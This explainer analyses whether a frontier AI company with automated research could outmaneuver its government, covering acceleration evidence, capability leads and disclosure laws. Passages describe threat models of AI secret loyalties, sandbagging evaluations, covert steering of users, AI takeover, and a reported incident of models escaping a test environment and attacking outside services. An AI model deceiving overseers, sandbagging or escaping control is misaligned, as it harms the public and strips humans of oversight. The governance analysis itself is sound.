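# Whether a frontier AI company could outmaneuver its own government

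## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Whether a frontier AI company could outmaneuver its own government is a question in AI governance, the study of how states, firms and the public should manage artificial intelligence. It concerns a company whose AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems. Such a company might develop software that is better than any human at strategy, law and persuasion, and might have it for some time before outsiders could examine it. Some writers think the company could hide the software, influence the rules that govern it, or act before the state responds. Others think the state would stop the company because it has legal power over the company's computers, money and people.

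### Companies, governments and AI that does research

A frontier company develops AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company's host government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, leadership and most of its assets. For all three companies, that is the US government. Foreign governments can fine a frontier company or ban its products, but only the host government can send law enforcement officers to its headquarters.

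AI companies improve their models largely by running experiments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behavior, and merge what works into a core training run. In automated AI research, AI systems design these experiments, run them and interpret the results. Most of these systems are agents, which are AI models that can carry out long tasks by themselves, for instance by writing and running code.

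All this happens through internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders get access. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write that companies now acknowledge that their internal agents are the real frontier of AI capability. If so, officials could not learn what the best AI can do by trying only the products on the market.

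An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 article for general readers, explains the mechanism through the work of Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought. Davidson suggests that the top human researchers behind the biggest innovations may number only in the double digits. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation could design the next. Perhaps the best objection, which Davidson also raises, is that experiments need computing power, and chips and electricity stay scarce however many researchers a company has. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds that full automation might only keep progress on its present trend. Gains in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to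 messier work.

The most advanced stage of the process is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

The speed of AI progress matters to a government partly because it affects the capability lead, which is how far one developer's best AI is ahead of another's, measured in calendar time or in capability. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argues in a post on Planned Obsolescence that a lead of a few months would mean a far larger gap in capability during an intelligence explosion than it does today.

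### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company graded its research and development work on a six-step scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. As Pistillo and colleagues summarize two of the steps, AI "collaborates" when agents do large chunks of a task under close human direction and people make the decisions and fit the parts together. AI "leads" when agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve.

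Anthropic estimates that its model, Claude, led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the work the company measured with full autonomy, as Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) also reports, so people were still involved in the 26% that Claude led. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August.

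Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code. The Next Web reported the share as 80% in June 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Pistillo and colleagues put it above 90% that November. But code is a weak measure of research. OpenAI cautions that such counts, though easy to gather, are hard to interpret because nobody is sure how they relate to progress.

OpenAI's own numbers have the same limitation but support the same conclusion. In mid-August its agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organization. By November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Yet high-level planning was only a minimal fraction of the agents' output. A researcher had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether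 to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff to find out whether any of this had made AI improve faster. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the gain. Pistillo and colleagues note that the doubling concerns well-specified tasks. Tasks in strategy, law and persuasion are mostly not well specified. Outsiders also cannot check METR's reasoning in full. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

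Public evidence was more ambiguous. IFP observed that, as of August 2026, independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI did not show a recent speedup. Mowshowitz's explanation is that one can still argue from released models alone that there was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, but the scores of unreleased models rule that out. An official who watched only the released models could therefore have missed the acceleration. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

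OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. Pistillo and colleagues cite both statements when they write that companies expect to fully automate AI research between 2027 and 2028. This slightly overstates OpenAI's goal, since its automated researcher is meant to work under human supervision. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's figures that predicts near-full automation by the end of 2027, but the trend it extends is only months old. In a simple METR forecast that IFP cites, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

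### What it means to outmaneuver a government

A company outmaneuvers its government when it gains a position that the government would have prevented if it had understood in time, and that the government then cannot or will not undo.

A position is something that lasts, such as a legal exemption or a place in the army's supply chain, so winning one argument at a hearing does not count.

The middle part of the definition is about what would have happened otherwise, and it excludes many cases. If officials would have done nothing even with the full facts, the company has not outmaneuvered them. Having the information is also not enough for understanding, since an agency can hold every relevant document and realize what they show together a year too late. A government counts as having understood only when people with the lawful authority to act have understood, so one well-informed official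 who keeps quiet for the company's sake does not count. Nobody can directly observe what a government would have done, but the laws it has already passed and the way officials react when they find out provide indirect evidence.

"Cannot or will not" means that a government may lack the means to reverse what the company did, or may have the means but be unwilling to accept the consequences, for example because shutting the company down would also shut down hospitals. If the government reverses the move within a few weeks, the company has tried to outmaneuver it and failed. The company's motives don't affect whether it has outmaneuvered the government. Its leaders may believe they are protecting the public, or may end up in this position without a plan.

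Outmaneuvering comes in four degrees, which differ in how much the government can still do afterwards.

A company **evades a rule** when it escapes the rule's effect while the law stays as it is, for example by splitting one large training run into several so that none is big enough to trigger a reporting duty. The government can still close the gap once it notices. Open defiance is different, although in both cases the company fails to do what the law demands. When a company announces that it will not comply and invites the regulator to sue, the government understands the situation from the start, and the outcome depends on each side's strength and nerve.

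**Shaping the rules.** The company obtains a favorable law or regulation that lawmakers would have refused if they had seen what the company did. This is harder to repair because the government must undo its own act. In ordinary lobbying, officials know who is asking and roughly what the client stands to gain, and they can say no. Years of lobbying may lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Much capture happens openly, with officials who know whom they are serving. That may be disgraceful, but it counts as outmaneuvering only if officials did not see the decisive part of what the company did.

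A **fait accompli** is an act that is finished before the other side can respond and is hard to reverse. For example, a company might publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can copy them. A court order could not retrieve the copies, so the government could only limit the damage. Because the company could publish quickly, it would not need to keep its plan secret for long.

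**Displacing the government** means that the company's leaders make decisions that belong to the state and officials cannot take them back, though parliaments and ministries may still meet. This differs from a coup by officials, in which a president, a minister or a group of generals seizes power that the law does not give them. The plotters might well use a frontier company's AI, but the company would then be their supplier, and power would go to people who already held public office. If the generals end up taking orders from the company's chief executive, the company has displaced the government.

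At any of these degrees, a company outmaneuvering its government could be confused with an AI acting against its own developer. In July 2026, as IFP recounts, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. OpenAI gained no advantage from this and was itself one of the victims. Researchers call such events loss of control. The two could be hard to tell apart if an AI worked through executives who believed the plan was theirs. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had been covertly assigned to favor one option chose that option 86% of the time. A workable test is whether the company's leaders could still call the scheme off and keep what it has won. If they could, the company is the one outmaneuvering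 the government.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a firm finishes a model in March, uses it for internal research, and announces it in September. No law requires the firm to report the model, and officials see nothing in the announcement that they would have wanted to stop. The firm has not outmaneuvered the government, because it gained six months on its rivals but did not gain any advantage over the government. The answer would change if the model could break into banking networks, the law required the firm to report that ability, and the firm used the six months to build something the government could no longer dismantle. The delay would then be evasion of a rule, and what the firm built during it might be a fait accompli.

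Suppose a legislator's short-staffed office asks a firm for help with a bill on AI audits. The firm's AI drafts four hundred pages, and everyone involved knows where the text came from. A cross-reference deep in the definitions, read together with the older statute it cites, exempts every model that a company uses only internally. The firm knows about the exemption, but the legislators pass the bill unaware of it. Two years later, officials discover the exemption and cannot find a majority to repeal it. This counts as outmaneuvering the government by shaping the rules, and it would count even if a human lawyer had written the clause. If the firm had explained the exemption at a hearing and the committee had kept it anyway, the episode would have been lobbying, however bad the law.

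An army that cannot operate without one firm's AI is the hardest of the three cases to classify, because dependence alone does not show that the firm outmaneuvered the government. A defense ministry may weigh the risk, judge the product worth it and sign, much as it might rely on the only maker of a particular jet engine. That would be the ministry's own choice, perhaps an unwise one, and nobody would have outmaneuvered it. The case would count as a fait accompli, however, if the ministry believed it could return to its old software within weeks, the firm's engineers knew the change would take two years, and the ministry would have paid for a second supplier had it known. It would become displacement if the firm began to dictate where the army may fight by threatening to withdraw the service.

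### The two rival positions

On one view, a frontier company could outmaneuver its government through the quality and quantity of thinking available to it. Tens of thousands of agents already work inside one company, and their successors might each be better than the best human lawyer or strategist. A government has to wait for hearings, budgets and elections, and it knows little about internal models beyond what companies choose to tell it. IFP lists cyber operations and social persuasion among the areas where such models might give a company a significant advantage, though it calls the risk speculative. Cotra goes further and imagines police and armed forces that rely entirely on one company's AI. The company would not have to fight anyone, because by the time officials saw the danger, the measures that could have stopped it would be gone or would require sacrifices they were unwilling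 to make.

On the other view, the government would win because it has power over things the company needs, however clever the company is. The company's AI runs on machines at known addresses, using electricity that someone else supplies. Its money sits in banks that obey court orders, and its staff can go to prison. These are chokepoints, inputs the company cannot do without and the state can cut off or seize. Officials could order this without having to outthink the company, and two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give cabinet secretaries emergency authority over AI. Automation may make the company more dependent on such inputs, since OpenAI expects computing power to matter more to its progress as other bottlenecks ease. As long as rival companies are only a few months behind, the government can also turn to one of them for AI nearly as good.

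## The argument that a company could win, premise by premise

The argument that a company could win begins by denying that a few months is a small gap between rivals. It has five premises:

1. Automated AI research turns a lead of months into a large gap in capability.
2. The resulting AI is better than any human at strategy, law, persuasion and cyber operations.
3. The company alone has such AI for long enough to use it.
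4. The government does not learn of the AI, or cannot judge it, in time.
5. The company can turn its advantage into a position that the government cannot or will not undo.

The company needs all five premises to hold. Suppose a reader gives each one a 70% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold. The whole argument then has about a 17% chance (0.7 to the fifth power). At 90% each, it has a 59% chance. So a reader can find every premise likely and still expect the government to win. How hard each premise is to satisfy also depends on the company's aim, since evading a reporting rule takes a far smaller advantage than displacing a government.

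### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which asked whether a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom's answer depended on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with how far the leading project is ahead of the next. If the change takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has begun. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it takes months, either outcome is possible. A company needs much less than world domination to outmaneuver its own government, so premise 5 requires less than a decisive strategic advantage.

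Cotra's post on Planned Obsolescence applies similar reasoning to today's companies. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who drive, people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, for instance to patch software as quickly as other AI finds holes in it. This works while several companies sell equally good systems. If one company gets far ahead, nobody else's AI can defend against its best systems. Cotra imagines two ways the company could exploit this. It could sell its AI to the army and the police but train it to follow the chief executive, which would fill the state with double agents. Or it could sell nothing and use the AI to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

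The most detailed treatment is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills useful for seizing power, and they worry about three risks. A few people might gain exclusive access to such AI. AI workers might have a singular loyalty, meaning that they openly obey one leader even when human soldiers or engineers would have refused. An AI might also have a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve the institution that bought it while working for someone else.

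These dangers reinforce one another. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, until an army or a ministry bought a model that had it. No employee would need to know, and outside auditors might miss it because their own AI was weaker. A secretly loyal model could also do badly in tests on purpose, which would make premise 4 more likely to hold.

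For premise 5, Forethought suggests that the company might hack autonomous weapons that the state already has, or secretly build its own. It might also use AI for conventional politics, including propaganda and finding weak points in constitutional law. The company would not have to defeat a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening. Much of the analysis concerns coups by officials such as presidents and generals, but Forethought thinks that leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of secret loyalties.

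A company could also win through economic growth. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but the idea is still "strikingly plausible". Such growth would be hard to miss, so it would count as outmaneuvering the government only if officials saw the sales figures but failed to understand in time what they meant for the state.

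All these versions assume that the AI does what the company's leaders want, which may well be false. Forethought notes that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, might help its makers seize power and then take it from them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems themselves could take over within six to twelve months. If that happened, both the government and the company would have lost.

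### How a lead of months could grow

Premise 1 depends on how much automation multiplies a company's lead. Suppose a company automates its research, which then runs m times as fast as before, and its closest rival reaches the same stage g months later. In those g months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in g × m months at the old rate. If the rival is three months behind, the leader gains three months of old-rate progress with no speed-up (m = 1), nine months with m = 3, and thirty months with m = 10. Thirty months is a little less than the time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

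The lead in calendar time stays at three months throughout. If the rival then automates and speeds up just as much, the gap in progress also stays where it is, because the rival follows the same path three months later.

The formula can understate the gap, since AI that improves itself might keep getting faster. If research runs at three times the old rate in the first month, six times in the second and twelve in the third, the leader gains 21 months of progress instead of nine. But at least three obstacles reduce the gap. The invented numbers below illustrate how much each could matter when g is three.

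| Speed-up (m) | No obstacle | Diminishing returns | Limited computing power | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 3 | 9 months | 6.5 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 30 months | about 19 months | about 6.5 months | 10 months |

Returns diminish when researchers find the easy improvements first. The table assumes the gain over the old rate halves every month, so a tenfold speed-up falls to 5.5 times in the second month and 3.25 in the third. For limited computing power, it assumes 40% of research time is spent waiting for experiments, which faster thinking can't shorten. Even infinitely fast AI researchers could then make the whole process only 2.5 times as fast. The last column assumes departing staff, published papers or spies let the rival follow one month behind instead of three.

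The obstacles can also combine. With a tenfold speed-up in thinking, the computing limit and the leaks together would leave the leader about 2.2 months ahead, measured at the old rate of progress, which is less than the three months it started with.

Davidson's models express the effect of diminishing returns as a single number, r. A common estimate of r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. If r is 1, doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, which is just enough to keep the process going. If r is below 1, the acceleration fades. If r is above 1, each round of improvement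 is bigger than the last, and in Davidson's illustration progress speeds up sharply within five to eight months without any growth in hardware.

Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether r is above or below 1, partly because some improvements help only in very large training runs. Past estimates of r may therefore have attributed gains to researchers that partly came from buying more chips, and there would be little time to buy more in a rapid intelligence explosion.

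Davidson shows the effect with made-up figures. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 units of computing power in 2025 and a better one on 30 units in 2026, and the old methods would have needed 100 units to match the new model. The new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had tried them on only 10 units, the old methods might have matched the result with 25, a gain of only 2.5 times. On these figures, the correction lowers r by about a quarter, enough to bring an r of 1.2 below the threshold of 1. Davidson thinks the correction is probably small in practice, but the measurements matter a good deal if the true value of r is close to 1. Davidson asks companies to publish them.

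### Whether research has already sped up

The best public estimate of today's speed-up comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

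METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. With that value for m, a three-month lead is worth about five months of progress at the old rate. It is hard to see how a company could overpower anything with a lead of that size.

The argument works only if the speed-up keeps growing. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check how large the obstacles in the table are.

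The acceleration itself has a serious rival explanation. On the web forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. That was around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody credited AI assistance then, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount about a year later. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time benefit from reasoning models, only later. If so, the pace should stay at its new level, and premise 1 would lose its best evidence.

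In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published another set of figures, the pretraining loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss on this sample fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

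Putting m = 7 into the formula would be a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. The old rate was so low that any real improvement would look enormous by comparison. Mowshowitz also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of text is small. Loss also reflects only half of the training process. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who released his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), notes that the curve does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve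 problems and write code.

The cause of the faster fall is also in dispute. Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. The post presents this as a possible explanation that anyone who credits AI has to rule out first. That seems right, and the published data do not rule it out.

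Anthropic has a safety threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which it defines as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already met it, and adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

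### How soon it might happen

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast when a company will have what they call a superhuman AI researcher. Roughly, a company has one when it would rather do its research with AI and no human researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In November 2026, all of them said this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. This second forecast bears more directly on premise 2, because those experts would include lawyers and political strategists.

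The authors used several methods, whose central dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods are far from independent, which makes their broad agreement weaker evidence. Several start from figures that METR or Anthropic supplied, and Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest single reason they changed their minds. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The surprise is a good reason to expect faster progress, but also a reason to distrust their models. The authors could not reach strong conclusions about where the old model had failed.

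The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes his debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. By then a government can pass several laws, train its own experts and learn from some mistakes, but it can do very little of this by next autumn. Still, both men agreed that their probabilities were not hugely far apart, and a 20% chance of such an event within about two years is too high for a government to reasonably ignore.

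### From mathematics to politics

Premise 2 requires skills that AI companies find hard to train. AI has advanced fastest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times overnight and have each attempt clearly marked right or wrong.

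Politics doesn't provide fast, repeatable feedback. A lobbying campaign may take two years to succeed or fail, and nobody can rerun the vote with a different speech to find out what made the difference. Opponents also change tactics when they notice that something works. A company could let its model practice on simulated senators, but the model would learn what persuades the simulation and would pick up any mistakes its designers made about real senators.

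The four skills in premise 2 differ in this respect. Cyber operations are close to mathematics, since an attempt to break into a computer either works or does not. In law, software can check whether a cited case exists, and perhaps whether a clause creates the exemption its drafter wanted, but only a judge can settle how a court will rule. A company can test persuasive messages on thousands of volunteers, but a volunteer's survey answer is very different from a minister's decision. Strategy is the hardest to train because important political conflicts are few and each is different.

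People who believe premise 2 can reasonably reply that human strategists learn under the same bad conditions. A long career might include a dozen real crises, and the AI only has to be better than the human strategists. It could draw on far more history than anyone can read, and a general skill such as finding the flaw in a long argument should help in a negotiation as well as in a proof.

Recent progress has been uneven, however. The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of AI capability around the time reasoning models arrived. It did not speed up on the fourth, which was based on a test that gave models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. This may be because developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind. If so, skills that developers cannot easily train, such as political strategy,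 may also lag.

So a company would probably have AI that is superhuman at hacking well before it had AI that is superhuman at statecraft. It might also be unable to tell when it had the latter. If nobody can check strategic advice before following it, a plan to outmaneuver a government might fail because the company's leaders trusted an AI that was confident but wrong. Measurement is becoming a problem even in easier fields. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. That makes premise 4 more plausible, because officials would be trying to judge systems that specialists struggle to test.

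### Whether the company would be alone

Cotra writes that, as of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for a couple of years, and the lead had changed hands. In nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI sped up in 2024 and passed its competitors, then Anthropic sped up in late 2025 and overtook it. OpenAI lost its lead even though it had been improving about twice as fast as before for roughly a year before Anthropic sped up. This is some of the best evidence against premise 3. It is limited because the speed-up may have come from a technique that anyone could adopt, while automated research would keep producing new techniques that the leader would not have to share.

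Forethought gives several reasons why the field could shrink. Training runs are becoming so expensive that few companies will be able to afford them. A leader could use its temporary advantage to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotage them. Governments might also merge the companies' work into a single national project for security reasons, which would remove the rivals a government could turn to. Forethought expects access to narrow within companies too. Once AI does the research, most employees will no longer need the best models, and a chief executive could claim unrestricted use of them on grounds of productivity.

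Other pressures also make it harder for one company to keep the best AI to itself. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself. That theft would end the company's monopoly but wouldn't help Washington, which would then face two powers with better AI than its own. Pachocki has proposed that developers adopt common limits and not go beyond each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If the leader did stop at a limit, its rivals would have time to catch up.

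How long a lead the company needs depends on what it wants to do. If m is 10 and the closest rival is three months behind, the company has far better AI than anyone else, but the rival will reach the same level in three months. Publishing a model's weights takes hours, and three months might be enough to slip a clause into a bill already moving through the legislature. But three months is very little time to build a weapons factory or make an army dependent on new software.

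People who agree that powerful AI is close can still disagree about the danger, partly because they expect it to change the physical world at different speeds. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many who feel little alarm expect AI to match human thinkers soon but to change the physical world slowly. To measure this disagreement, Cotra proposes asking how many years of progress, at the human pace, fields such as robotics and materials science would make in each calendar year once AI did all their intellectual work. If the answer is one or two, a company with a three-month lead would have to rely on software, persuasion and the law. If it is fifty, three months would equal more than twelve years of ordinary engineering, and the company might also have time to build a factory.

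## What governments are entitled to know about models used inside a company

A three-month lead helps a company much more if officials take two of those months to find out about it. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on what the law requires a company to tell the government about unreleased models, and partly on whether anyone can check what the company says. In late 2026, California required regular reports on the risks of such models and New York was about to, but federal law did not.

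### Why most AI rules begin at release

Most AI rules follow the pattern of product safety law, in which most of a company's legal duties begin when it sells the product. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that this pattern fits internal deployment badly. When a model stays inside the company, regulators miss the evidence they would otherwise get without asking, from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and rivals' searches for weaknesses. The model may also be more dangerous than the public version, since companies often use internal versions that comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs.

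Kwon and Casper compared two state laws, a federal bill and the EU's rules, and found three gaps, one of which is unclear scope. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers hand over code, training data and even model weights on request, and would bar those that refuse from deploying their models. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that never meant to release its model.

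Another gap is that companies assess a model at fixed points, but the model keeps changing between them. Kwon and Casper imagine that a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do things that nobody assessed. If the company judges each change to be minor, it need not report any of them until its next regular summary.

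Regulators still cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist. An agency normally establishes that a law covers a company before demanding its documents, but the facts needed to establish this for an AI company, such as how much computing power went into a model, may be available only in those documents. By contrast, government inspectors at American nuclear plants see monitoring data in real time, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

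A company that wants to outmaneuver its government probably gains more from regulators not knowing about a model than from a loophole in the law. Lawmakers can amend a vague definition, but if nobody outside the company knows the model exists, even a clear duty to report it depends on the company's honesty.

### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, are the most explicit laws about companies' internal use of AI models. The EU's AI Act covers it less directly, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how signatories can meet its requirements. The table follows Kwon and Casper's reading of the rules as of January 2026.

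| Rules | Who receives the information | What it covers for internal models | How often | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of the company's own assessments of catastrophic risk; safety incidents | Every three months; incidents within 15 days | None |
| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The same, plus registration of the company | Every three months; incidents within 72 hours; registration every two years | None |
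| EU AI Act and Code | The EU's AI Office | A high-level description of safety procedures; serious incidents | Mainly after changes the company considers material | The office can request more documents |

Both state laws also require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. Companies must review these assessments before they use a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines that word. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would surely count as extensive use, but a dozen executives and lawyers consulting a new model about political strategy might not, even though their use could do far more to help a company outmaneuver a government.

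A bigger limitation is that the reports cover only catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these roughly as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. A model could be better than any human lobbyist without doing any of these things. A company could therefore obey SB 53 in full, and California would still learn about only one of the four skills in premise 2, cyber operations.

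California and New York have to take what companies report on trust, because their laws require summaries but not the underlying test results. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation if it learns of one. It may be most likely to learn of one from an employee, and the law protects some employees who report problems. California may also pass the reports to the federal government, but it doesn't have to. New York's register will list the companies that build frontier models in the state but not the models they have, and the law is not due to take effect until January 2027.

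European law may reach further on paper. The AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper think this covers most internal systems that do commercial work in the EU. But a model that only engineers in San Francisco use may fall outside the Act. A company must submit the detailed report on a model's capabilities only when it places the model on the market. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this report must describe how the company uses the model to develop other models, but that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal deployments a company should disclose. Any information the AI Office receives also goes to the EU, which is not the host government of any of the leading companies.

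California moved toward outside checks on AI developers in 2026. In September it passed a law on independent verification organizations, private bodies that would examine developers, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The governor issued an order the same month expressing interest in placing outside evaluators inside companies. In November a state agency recommended requiring companies to report how far AI has automated their research, which would need new legislation.

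Federal law might override much of this. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, though it was still a proposal when AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarized it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was unsure it was better than no bill.

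### What Washington can see

The federal government once had a broader right to know. In 2023 President Biden issued an order requiring companies to report on the training and safety testing of their largest models, whether or not they planned to release them. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

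Since then, federal access has been voluntary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024, which provided for access to major new models before and after release. By November 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Government experts can usefully examine an unreleased system if the company lets them in. Charnock and colleagues report that both companies let CAISI and its British counterpart try unreleased versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways around them, including some that worked on almost any request, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters.

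An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary process that gives the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before its public release. It also directed the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of how well such models can carry out cyberattacks. Because the access is tied to public release, the order does not cover a model that a company never plans to release. Access to other models may still come late. If a company finished a model in March and released it in September, officials might not see it until August.

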